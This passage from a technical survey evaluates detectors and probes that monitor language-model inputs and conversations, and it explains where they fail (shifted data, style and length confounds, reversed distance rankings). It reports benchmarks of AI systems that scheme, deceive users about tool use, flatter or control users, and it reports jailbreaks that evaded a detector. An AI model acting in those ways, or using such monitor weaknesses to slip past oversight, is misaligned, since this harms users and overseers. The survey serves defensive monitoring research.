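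Some results support the assumption. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on attacks that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions. On OR-Bench, which tests for false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful, the mixture version flagged 22% of safe prompts, compared with 44% for DuoGuard and 15% for Llama Guard 3.

But when Ganguly and colleagues treated preferred chatbot responses as normal and rejected ones as outliers, no method did much better than chance. The preferred responses also contained plenty of toxic text. Chen and colleagues found that their own detector, FreqMask-KM, missed an attack designed only to stop LLaMA3-8B from refusing, not to evade detection. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests, and the detector flagged none of them.

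It is unclear how much of T3's performance comes from its use of neighbourhoods. A nearest-neighbour method on one of the three encoders had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79 on six collections of toxic text, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the full method, so choosing reference examples near the input was not enough to match it. The rest of the gain could come from the additional encoders, the other neighbourhood measures or the comparison within the batch. A fixed score on good sentence vectors can also do well. In a separate demonstration, a Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944 at separating safe from toxic text, compared with 0.733 for the ordinary distance from the mean.

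### Nearest neighbours across layers

Earlier work also used reference examples but took features from every layer. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) tested detectors on text classifiers built from BERT and similar models, with more than 180 pairs of normal and outlier datasets. On the last layer alone, similarity to the closest training example had an average AUROC of 0.92, the same as the Mahalanobis distance, so choosing a reference example for each input brought no gain there.

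The improvement came from scoring an input at every layer and treating the list of scores as a new set of features. A second anomaly detector then measured how unusual the list was compared with those of training examples. The best of several such combinations for each score raised performance to 0.99 for nearest-example similarity and 0.94 for the Mahalanobis distance. Reporting only the best combinations makes these figures slightly optimistic.

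A plain average over layers gave 0.93 for the nearest-example similarity but only 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance. A few layers probably dominated the Mahalanobis average, because Mahalanobis distances can differ greatly in scale from layer to layer, while cosine similarities always lie between −1 and 1.

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses a score that can safely be averaged across layers. It stores the last-token hidden states of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs, both text and images. At each layer l, it finds the k stored examples closest to the new input and computes f_l, the share of them that are malicious. The final score is the mean of f_l over a range of neighbouring layers.

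Unlike nearest-neighbour distance to safe examples, this vote approximates the likelihood ratio. Near an input x, malicious and harmless examples occur in proportion to 20,000·p₁(x) and 45,000·p₀(x), so

f/(1 − f) ≈ (20,000/45,000)·r(x).

If half of the neighbours are malicious, r(x) is about 2.25. The method needs thousands of labelled attacks, and it can estimate r(x) only where it has examples nearby.

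On the vision-language model Phi-3.5, Azov and colleagues' fully tuned detector had an F1 of 0.87 and flagged 0.5% of harmless text inputs, while RCS-KCD, the most similar earlier method, flagged 32%. RCS-KCD had the higher F1 on this model, but Azov and colleagues' detector had the higher balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless inputs accepted) on all three models compared. Both methods use labelled nearest neighbours, but RCS-KCD first trains a projection of the hidden states and scores individual layers, so the comparison measures the effects of the representation and the averaging rather than of adaptivity.

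Azov and colleagues also tested their settings on Gemma-4-E2B, a model they had not used to choose the number of neighbours or the layers. With the old threshold, F1 was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. Resetting only the threshold raised F1 to 0.79 on text and 0.98 on images. Nearly all of the error on images had therefore come from the threshold rather than from the neighbour-based ranking of inputs.

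## Training on unsafe examples, and what happens when the unsafe inputs change

The supervised probe in the tests by Chen and colleagues had an advantage, because its training set contained the same kinds of unsafe input as the test. With enough data, a trained detector ranks inputs by

r_train(x) = p_train(x)/p₀(x),

where p_train is the distribution of the unsafe examples in its training set. If attackers later send prompts from another distribution, the best score changes, but the detector keeps using the old one.

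Suppose two independent features have variance 1 in every class, safe inputs average (0, 0), and the unsafe training examples average (3, 0). The log-ratio is 3x₁ − 4.5, so the trained score ignores the second feature. These are its AUROCs on three kinds of attack, next to those of the distance from the safe mean:

| Average of the unsafe inputs | Trained score | Distance from safe mean |
|---|---|---|
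| (3, 0), as in training | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| (0, 3) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| (−3, 0) | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The distance detects attacks equally well in every direction, with an AUROC of 1 − ½e^(−9/4), or about 0.95. The trained score does slightly better than the distance on the attack it was trained on and no better than chance on the second, and it almost always rates the third attack as safer than safe inputs. In a real hidden state, uninformative entries would lower the distance's AUROC.

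### Five probes on familiar and shifted data

Bajwa and Poesio measured how much worse trained and untrained probes perform when the data change. For three behaviours, they tested difference of means and logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B, each with last-token and mean pooling, along with an attention probe that used a logistic rule.

High-stakes detection means spotting conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. The probes trained on synthetic single prompts, and the shifted test used 2,984 real conversations with several turns. For deception, each training example was a system prompt describing the assistant as honest or deceptive, followed by the beginning of a true statement. The shifted tests were 54 examples about goal-driven lying and 742 role-plays. For sycophancy, the probes learned to recognise replies that agree with a user's false claim about a subject such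 as a city or a company, and the shifted test used arithmetic.

Each cell gives the AUROC on held-out examples from the training source, then the AUROC on the shifted data:

| Probe | High stakes | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.885 → 0.687 | 0.948 → 0.696 | 0.976 → 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.962 → 0.737 | 1.000 → 0.679 | 0.928 → 0.802 |
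| Logistic regression, last token | 0.968 → 0.686 | 0.996 → 0.571 | 0.975 → 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.993 → 0.774 | 1.000 → 0.722 | 0.970 → 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.996 → 0.755 | 1.000 → 0.685 | 0.974 → 0.861 |

On high-stakes prompts, the attention probe did best when the test data came from the same source as the training data. On real conversations, mean-pooled logistic regression did slightly better than the attention probe (95% confidence intervals of 0.76–0.79 and 0.74–0.77, respectively). The two last-token probes did worst, which would make sense if the evidence is spread over a whole conversation.

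The deception column averages two different tests. As in training, the assistant in the 54-example set gives the same answer in both versions, and only the system prompt determines whether it is a lie. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on this set. In the role-plays, the answer itself is honest or false, and the best probe scored only 0.706.

For sycophancy, the last token worked best. The replies follow a template and differ mainly near the end, for example in whether the assistant says that 18 − 12 is 5 or 6, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the signal. The arithmetic test keeps the template, which probably explains the smaller drop. These scores may still overstate how well the probes detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic reply repeats the user's claim, as does an honest reply to a user who is right. Bajwa and Poesio included such honest replies among the negative examples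 but did not check how well the probes separate them from sycophantic ones.

On shifted data, the better way of computing the direction depended on the pooling. Logistic regression beat the difference of means for all three behaviours with mean pooling. With the last token, the difference of means did better on deception and sycophancy and equally well on high stakes. The setup slightly favours the difference of means, because Bajwa and Poesio chose each layer by how well the difference of means performed at that layer.

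The losses are much larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attention probe's recall on high-stakes inputs fell from 94.4% to 7.3%, and the other four probes had even lower recall on the real conversations. On arithmetic sycophancy, the last-token difference of means caught 20.0% of cases, and no other probe caught more than 5.2%. Bajwa and Poesio computed recall separately for each test set, so the losses came from the probes ranking too many normal examples near the top, not from an outdated threshold.

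Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the model was too small. McKenzie and colleagues, who created the high-stakes training data, reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on the same conversations with a model of 70 billion parameters. But size alone may not close the gap, because in their direct comparison of models, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised a probe's score only from 0.887 to 0.916.

### Probes that learn the wrong difference

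A probe can also fail because harmfulness was not the only difference between its safe and unsafe training examples. Suppose harm shifts one feature by 1, and the unsafe examples also have a different style of phrasing, which shifts another feature by 3. Both features have variance 1. With equal numbers of each class, the best rule on this data flags a prompt if

x₁ + 3x₂ > 5,

and it classifies 94% of held-out examples correctly. Yet it catches only 10% of harmful prompts written in the safe style, and it flags 90% of safe prompts written in the harmful style.

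Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much the same pattern in real probes. They trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When training and test prompts came from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%. They then trained on ordinary instructions from a collection called Alpaca and one set of harmful prompts, and tested on collections the probe had not seen. These are the results for two Llama 3.1 models, in percent:

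| Harmful prompts in training | Model size | Accuracy, same sources | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 8B | 99.5 | 41.7 | 29.0 | 14.0 |
| BeaverTailsEval | 70B | 99.6 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 8B | 99.4 | 15.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 70B | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5.4 |

Each probe used its own threshold, and in the top row a lower one might have caught some of the missed attacks. In the bottom row the probe flagged harmless prompts more than ten times as often as harmful ones, so the ranking itself was wrong. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so the probe may have learned only to tell questions from instructions. The larger model did worse here, which counts against the idea that scale will solve the problem.

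Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short phrases. These were 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, and mostly above 95%. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a probe recognises harm. The naive Bayes results don't prove that the probes use the same words, a question that a further experiment addresses more directly.

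In one test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the false-positive rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process.

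Other layers and classifiers gave similar results. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the answers were at least 96.5% accurate on every collection, so these models could evidently make the distinction that the probes missed.

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one safe and one harmful collection, with at most 500 prompts from each, so a prompt's source always matched its label. Their experiments therefore support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the problem is inherent to probing. Adding harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones to the training set would test whether better data can fix the problem.

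### Asking the model to classify first

David and Fomin (2026) partly address this problem in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They trained each probe on 12 of 13 benchmarks of attacks and ordinary chat, then tested it on the one left out. They followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, then read the model's hidden state. The system then deletes the instruction from the model's working memory, so the reply to the user stays the same and the method adds little computation.

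The table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with no added text:

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| A request to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The meaningless labels A and B worked almost as well as the real ones, so most of the improvement seems to come from preparing the model to classify at all. Naming the real classes did improve recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The method also improved probes that pool over many tokens in 110 of 120 combinations of model, layer, pooling and added text.

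The effects varied widely across datasets. On Llama, classification raised the AUROC from 80 to 90 on one dataset and from 81 to 91 on another, but changed it little where the probe was already good. The request to read carefully lowered it from 83 to 63 on a third dataset, although its average effect was close to zero. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe now recognises harm. Their added text gives every prompt the same ending, but a probe could still rely on phrasing earlier in the prompt.

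### Combining a trained detector with a distance

The two-feature example suggests another approach, which is to keep the trained score for familiar attacks and add a distance for unfamiliar ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built the MOOD benchmark to test this. It covers failures by the AI system itself as well as harmful requests.

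The trained detector in MOOD is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify whole conversations as safe or unsafe. Published guard models have been trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations and held back seven kinds of failure. One is jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In the other six, the assistant schemes against the user, flatters the user to an extreme degree, tries to control the user's behaviour, writes insecure code, or deceives the user about its use of software tools (two sets).

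They combined the scores as

s(x) = s_guard(x) + λ·s_OOD(x),

and chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. This rule needs no examples of the new failures. It also limits what the operator can lose, since any gain on new failures comes at no cost on the old ones, at least on the data used to set λ.

One s_OOD was the perplexity of the conversation under a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-token hidden state from the safe conversations. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate for detectors based on Gemma 2 9B, in percent. The last column shows a guard model with more varied training data and no distance added:

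| Unsafe conversations | Guard | + perplexity | + Mahalanobis | + both | Guard also trained on the six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 | – |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 61.2 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 30.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
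| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 | 58.2 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
| Average reported | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 | – |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 51.8 |

Feng and colleagues' averages include familiar kinds of failure, so they overstate how well every method catches new ones. Excluding the familiar kinds lowers all the figures by about seven points but slightly increases the gain from adding a distance.

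The case for using both scores rather than the Mahalanobis distance alone is weak. On the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, the distance alone scores 46.7% and the combination scores 46.5%. The reversal comes from the conversations about missing or failed tools, where the leaderboard lists the distance's recall as 17.4% instead of 2.7%.

Perplexity failed on the two tool-deception sets because only a few tokens in those conversations are surprising, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. Extreme flattery affects many tokens, and perplexity helped more there than the distance did. For insecure code, no method caught much more than the 1% that random flagging would catch.

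The distance's performance depended on which hidden states were used to compute it. The reported average was 44.8% with the guard model's last token, compared with 39.3% to 40.6% with mean or max pooling or with the same model before its safety training. Safety training had concentrated the relevant information in the last token's hidden state, which improved the distance's performance.

Feng and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs by training five guard models, which they expected to disagree on such inputs, and taking the highest score. Recall fell slightly, to 37.1%, because the five models made nearly the same mistakes.

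### Harmless conversations in Swahili

A distance cannot distinguish a new kind of attack from a new kind of harmless request. To measure the resulting false positives, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the safety training set. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-positive rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

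Even a small share of such traffic can nearly double the false-positive rate. If 1% of normal conversations were in Swahili, and the detector flagged 98.4% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 98.4% = 1.97%, compared with a target of 1%.

When Feng and colleagues added only 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for fitting the distance, the false-positive rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

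Some algebra shows how so few examples can have such an effect. If a group makes up a share f of the fitting data and its mean lies at an offset v from the overall mean, the group alone contributes at least f·vvᵀ to the covariance S. This implies

vᵀS⁻¹v ≤ 1/f,

so the group's mean cannot have a squared distance above 1/f. If 20 examples were one in 2,000 of the fitting data, the limit would be 2,000. Feng and colleagues give typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared.

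Harmful conversations in Swahili would also stop looking unusual, so the guard model would have to catch them. It raised no false alarms on Swahili, but that might only be because it gives low scores to everything in the language. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to check this.

### Larger models and more varied training data

An operator could instead use a larger guard model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the reported average recall rose from 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% with 32 billion. Adding both extra scores to the smallest model raised its recall to 36.7%, slightly above that of the largest. Most of this advantage came from scheming, where the smallest model with both scores had a recall of 43.3%, compared with 24.8% for the largest model. The largest model was better at detecting attempts to control the user.

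The gain from adding a distance does not always persist as models grow. On Gemma 2 27B, the two extra scores together added only 0.4 points, while the Mahalanobis distance alone added 2.6. Feng and colleagues suspect their training settings did not suit that model. The gain also depends on the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, the Mahalanobis distance added about one point of recall at a 0.5% false-positive rate and twelve at 2%.

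More varied training data had a larger effect (last column of the table). Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus six of the seven new kinds, then tested it on the seventh. Average recall on the unseen kind was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% from adding both scores. Recall improved mostly on scheming and the two tool-deception sets. Adding both scores did slightly better on jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling replies.

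This may be partly because some of the kinds are alike. Training on hidden tool use alone raised recall on missing or failed tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, nearly as much as training on all six other kinds. To separate this effect from any benefit of variety itself, Feng and colleagues trained six guard models, each with one additional kind, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. Together, the six models caught 47.0% on average. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably.

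That comparison puts the single model at a disadvantage, because six detectors that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%. The single model still caught more while flagging only 1%. For an operator who can obtain examples of other failures, broader training seems a better first step than adding a distance score. The distance score is still useful for failures unlike any of the collected examples.

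### Outliers written by a language model

When real examples are scarce, a language model can write some. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used Llama 3 70B to generate stand-ins for each type of outlier, then trained Llama 2 13B to sort text into two normal classes and an outlier class. For comparison, they trained the same model on real outliers. These are the percentages of outliers missed at a 5% false-positive rate:

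| Normal text | Outliers | Synthetic training outliers | Real training outliers | Energy score, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Online comments | Film-review sentences | 10.2 | 0.1 | 70.4 |
| Online comments | Hateful and neutral statements (ToxiGen) | 12.7 | 4.8 | 84.9 |
| One category of harmful chat | Two other categories | 55.8 | 22.0 | 92.5 |
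| One category of harmful chat | Two further categories | 66.4 | 50.6 | 92.9 |

The energy score in the last column measures the confidence of a classifier trained only on normal text. Training on synthetic outliers worked better than the energy score in every row, and as well as training on real outliers when the outliers came from a different domain. The bottom two rows are closest to the problem of catching a new kind of harm, and there the detector trained on synthetic outliers missed more than half of the outliers.

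The method also assumes that the operator knows which type of outlier to ask for. Abbas and colleagues prompted the model with the type in mind, so their results apply when the operator has anticipated the threat but has no examples of it. Some coverage carries over to related types. A detector trained on synthetic hateful statements and maths problems missed none of the programming problems, though its training data included no programming.

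### Updating after deployment

Operators can also retrain on new attacks as they appear. *AdaptiveGuard* computes an input's Mahalanobis distances to the safe and unsafe means and takes the smaller one. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as a new attack and makes a small update to its GPT-2-based safety filter.

The test used ten types of jailbreak, including prompts in code, in ciphers and in Zulu. Thresholding the distance caught 95.5% of them, and 96.8% of the flags were correct. These figures imply about 33 false alarms among 954 familiar prompts, or 3.5%, whereas a threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores should give about 1%. Training had used 17,176 other jailbreak prompts as auxiliary outliers, so the attacks in the test were not entirely new.

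The filter then learned from the detected prompts one at a time. It typically needed two updates to reach its best recall on a given attack, compared with four for Llama Guard, a widely used guard model. Its F1 on familiar prompts stayed within 0.4 points of its initial value of about 85%. Updating all the filter's parameters instead of a small added set lowered F1 to 80%.

These updates contained only real attacks, which makes the task too easy. A filter could score perfectly by treating everything in Zulu as unsafe, and the familiar prompts would not reveal the mistake because they are all in ordinary English. In live traffic, the same distance would also flag harmless requests in Zulu, just as it flagged the Swahili conversations in MOOD. If the system labelled those requests as attacks, each update would make the false alarms worse, so somebody has to check the flagged prompts before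 the filter learns from them.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) presents a method that relies on human checking and updates both the score and the threshold. The method aims to accept as many normal inputs as possible while missing at most 5% of outliers. They tested it only on images and some simulated data.

Reviewers label every flagged input and a random 20% of those that pass. Each outlier found in the 20% sample counts as five, because reviewers check only one in five of the inputs that pass. If they find 95 outliers among the flagged inputs and one in the sample, the estimated miss rate is 5/(95 + 5) = 5%. The system periodically trains a small network on the labelled outliers to improve the score. It then sets the threshold so that the estimated miss rate plus a safety margin stays below 5%.

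Yamada and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true miss rate also stays below the limit, as long as the outliers keep coming from the same distribution. The proof requires the system to estimate the miss rate only from inputs collected after it last trained the score, because the estimate would be too low if it included outliers the score had learned from. The experiments used all past labels and a smaller margin, so they do not test the guarantee.

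With CIFAR-10 as the normal images, the miss rate stayed below 5% while the outliers did not change. When the method started from the energy score, learning a new score improved the share of normal images accepted by more than 40%, compared with updating only the threshold. When the outliers changed from street scenes and other places to CIFAR-100 objects, the miss rate temporarily exceeded the 5% limit. It rose further above the limit with the learned score than with a fixed one, because the learned score had specialised in the earlier outliers. The learned score then recovered and again accepted more normal images than the fixed score.

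The number of labels needed would be a serious obstacle for a chatbot. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and a 5% chance of failure, the margin in the theorem falls below 5% only after about 33,000 labelled outliers. The smaller margin used in the experiments would require about 820. Until it has those labels, the system sends every input to a person. One image in five was an outlier in the experiments, but if only one prompt in a thousand is unsafe, reviewers would have to read about 820,000 prompts before the detector could let any through without review.

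## Checking that a score ranks inputs the right way

A high AUROC can result from the choice of test inputs, and a detector with useful features can still rank unsafe inputs as the most normal. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) shows both problems in a detector that uses hidden states from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The detector summarises each input in nine features that describe how the hidden states change from layer to layer, such as how far they turn between neighbouring layers. It scores each input by its Mahalanobis distance from the average of 200 to 250 normal inputs, treating a larger distance as more suspicious.

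### Fixing the direction before testing

Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. A researcher who looks at the test labels and then keeps the better sign reports

max(A, 1 − A) = ½ + |A − ½|,

which can never fall below 0.5. With 50 inputs per class, the AUROC of a worthless score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so this practice would give it about 0.55 on average.

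Choosing the sign this way also turns an unsupervised method into a supervised one. A distance from normal data needs no outliers because larger distances are defined as more suspicious. Someone who decides that smaller distances are more suspicious must have learned it from labelled outliers. *Graph Anomaly Detection as Finite-Horizon Control* (2026) calls the reversal "an oracle operation" and reports reversed scores only as a diagnostic. Choosing the sign can change a result substantially. Saghir selected the nine features on four tasks (toxic chat, hate speech, spam and jailbreak prompts) and let the sign differ between tasks during the search, which gave an average AUROC of 0.721. With larger distance fixed as suspicious, the same features averaged 0.628.

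An operator may still choose the sign using separate labelled data and call the method semi-supervised. On new examples from the four tasks, this raised Saghir's average from 0.575 to 0.625. But an operator with labels can usually do more than choose a sign. On hate speech, the reversed distance scored 0.556, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples with the same features scored 0.644.

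Reversing a score's sign may help against one kind of outlier but hurt against another. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) treated each class of an image collection in turn as the outliers and fitted three standard detectors to the remaining classes. On the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 43% of cases. Reversing the sign would have raised it above 0.5 in those cases but lowered it below 0.5 in most of the others. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, only 3% of cases fell below 0.5. Its classes overlap less, with an average of 24% of an image's nearest neighbours belonging to a different class, compared with 76% on CIFAR-10.

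The right direction also depends on what the operator wants to predict. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that a score that ranks inputs well by harmful intent can rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones.

### Matching input lengths

Suppose a score measures only whether a message is long, and 80% of spam messages are long but only 20% of normal ones are. A random spam message outscores a random normal one 64% of the time and ties with it 32% of the time. AUROC counts ties as half, so it is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though the score can't distinguish spam from normal messages of the same length.

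To remove this effect, Saghir sorted inputs into ten bins by token count, drew equal numbers of normal inputs and outliers from each bin, and computed the AUROC over all the inputs drawn. The table compares the distance score with three scores adapted from other detectors. Input-D²H measures how widely the hidden states of an input's tokens spread and how far they drift between layers. Input-TV measures how unevenly an input's distance from normal changes across layers, and CED-1C compares an input's distance with those of nearby normal examples. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after matching:

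| Score | Toxic chat | Hate speech | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.919 → 0.530 |
| Input-TV | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.528 → 0.805 |
| CED-1C | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.561 → 0.573 | 0.890 → 0.828 |
| Distance on nine features | 0.419 → 0.420 | 0.379 → 0.395 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

Input-D²H looked like the best of the four spam detectors before matching but was the worst afterwards. Spam messages had, on average, 2.3 times as many tokens as normal ones. In the hate-speech data, the two classes had the same average length, and matching changed little.

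Length can also hide a signal, as it did for Input-TV on spam. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports a milder case, in which removing the effect of length raised a probe's AUROC from 0.466 to 0.510.

Matching the classes by length left only 30% of the spam data for the distance score, so the matched figure describes only the lengths that both classes share. If real spam is longer, length is legitimate evidence, but a token count provides the same evidence without a detector.

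Two simpler checks keep all the data. A researcher can compute the AUROC of length alone and require a probe to beat it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that character count alone separated its harmful prompts from its harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.654, although their average lengths were close, at 86 and 74 characters. A researcher can also subtract the part of the score that a regression on length predicts, then recompute the AUROC. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) did this for a log-likelihood ratio, which grows in size with length because it is summed over tokens. The AUROC for single answers changed by at most 0.01 in all but one comparison, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

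### Useful features with a backward ranking

With lengths matched, the distance score had an AUROC below 0.5 on toxic chat and hate speech. Saghir repeated the test on new examples from the same sources, again matched for length. On hate speech, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.444 (95% interval 0.405 to 0.492), so it tended to rank hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones. The linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.644 on the same inputs. On toxic chat, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.457 and the classifier 0.656, though the interval for the distance score, 0.374 to 0.540, includes the chance level of 0.5.

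The nine features therefore contain information that the distance discards. Saghir also trained a flexible curve to predict the label from the distance alone, using the same labelled examples as the linear classifier, and it reached only 0.547 on hate speech. Most of the useful information is in the direction in which an input differs from the average, but the distance measures only the size of the difference.

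That explains a weak ranking but not a backward one. Let μ be the mean of the normal reference inputs and P the inverse of their covariance, and take any group of test inputs with mean ν and covariance C. Writing x − μ as (x − ν) + (ν − μ) and multiplying out gives

(x − μ)ᵀP(x − μ) = (ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + 2(ν − μ)ᵀP(x − ν) + (x − ν)ᵀP(x − ν).

Now average over the group. The first term is constant, and the second vanishes because x − ν averages zero. The third becomes tr(PC), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. So

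mean squared distance = (ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + tr(PC).

The first part is the displacement of the group's centre from the reference, and the second is the group's spread around that centre. The identity holds for any distribution with finite variances, Gaussian or not.

A group can therefore have a distant centre and still score low. Take one feature with μ = 0 and P = 1, four normal inputs at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and two outliers at 0.5 and 1.5:

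| | Centre | Displacement | Spread | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Outliers | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The outliers' centre is farther from the reference, but their average squared distance is a quarter as large. The outlier has the larger distance in two of the eight pairs of one outlier and one normal input, so the AUROC is 0.25. Using the raw feature value as a linear score ranks the outlier higher in five pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.625. The earlier example where density scores fail, with outliers that follow a narrow bell curve, is the same case except that their centre is not shifted.

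The identity concerns averages, so it doesn't determine AUROC, which compares individual inputs. If nine out of ten outliers had a distance of 0.5 and the tenth had a distance of 10, their mean squared distance would be 10.2, twice that of the normal inputs, but the AUROC would be only 0.1.

### What happens when the spreads are equal

Saghir tested the role of spread by moving the outliers' feature vectors towards or away from their own centre,

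x′ = ν + α(x − ν), with α = √(tr(PC_normal)/tr(PC_outlier)),

which leaves the centre in place and gives both groups the same spread term. In the small example α is √20, or 4.47. The outliers move to −1.24 and 3.24, and the AUROC rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

The results on real inputs were less tidy. The second and third columns give the outliers' displacement and spread minus those of the normal inputs, and the last gives the 95% interval for the change in AUROC. Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, appears twice because Saghir ran a validation study and then a larger test:

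| Data | Displacement | Spread | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread | Interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.457 | 0.572 | +0.036 to +0.208 |
| Hate speech | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.444 | 0.545 | +0.029 to +0.143 |
| Civil Comments, validation | +0.14 | −1.86 | 0.478 | 0.542 | +0.026 to +0.095 |
| Civil Comments, test | +0.18 | −0.53 | 0.467 | 0.488 | −0.011 to +0.054 |
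| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.742 | 0.636 | −0.140 to −0.046 |

In every row, the outliers' centre is farther away than the normal inputs' centre. Where the ranking is backward, the outliers' smaller spread has a larger effect than their farther centre. Spam messages vary more than normal ones, so equalising the spread pulled them closer together and removed part of the difference that made them detectable. In the Civil Comments test, the outliers' mean squared distance ended up larger than that of the normal comments, but the AUROC stayed below 0.5.

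Nobody could deploy this correction, because it needs labels to identify the outliers and may move feature vectors to places that no real text reaches. An operator could instead scale each feature vector to the same length, as Müller and Hein do for images. Saghir tried a version of this on the Civil Comments test after seeing the first results. AUROC rose from 0.467 to 0.521 (interval 0.497 to 0.545), so the score may now rank inputs the right way, but it is hardly useful.

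The reversals don't seem to depend on one model or one choice of features. Across five models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, the AUROC stayed on the same side of 0.5 in 19 of 20 comparisons and was exactly 0.5 in the other. Selecting the features without the hate-speech data gave an AUROC of 0.431 on that data. Saghir also tested ironic tweets against other tweets, with every setting fixed in advance. The distance had an AUROC of 0.435 and the distance to the ten nearest normal examples had 0.415, while a trained linear classifier reached 0.614.

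Reversed rankings are also far from universal. On ten further datasets, five AUROCs were reliably above 0.5 and the other five were too uncertain to place above or below it. The score worked as intended on news topics (0.687), product reviews (0.566) and encyclopedia entries (0.792). On two collections of offensive and toxic text it was slightly below 0.5, with intervals that included 0.5. Perhaps toxic and ironic texts resemble one another more than ordinary texts do, whereas a change of topic moves the centre a long way, but Saghir does not settle the cause. Nobody can tell in advance whether the score will rank a new threat correctly, so an operator has to check the ranking on examples of each kind of outlier that matters.

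### Holding out whole datasets

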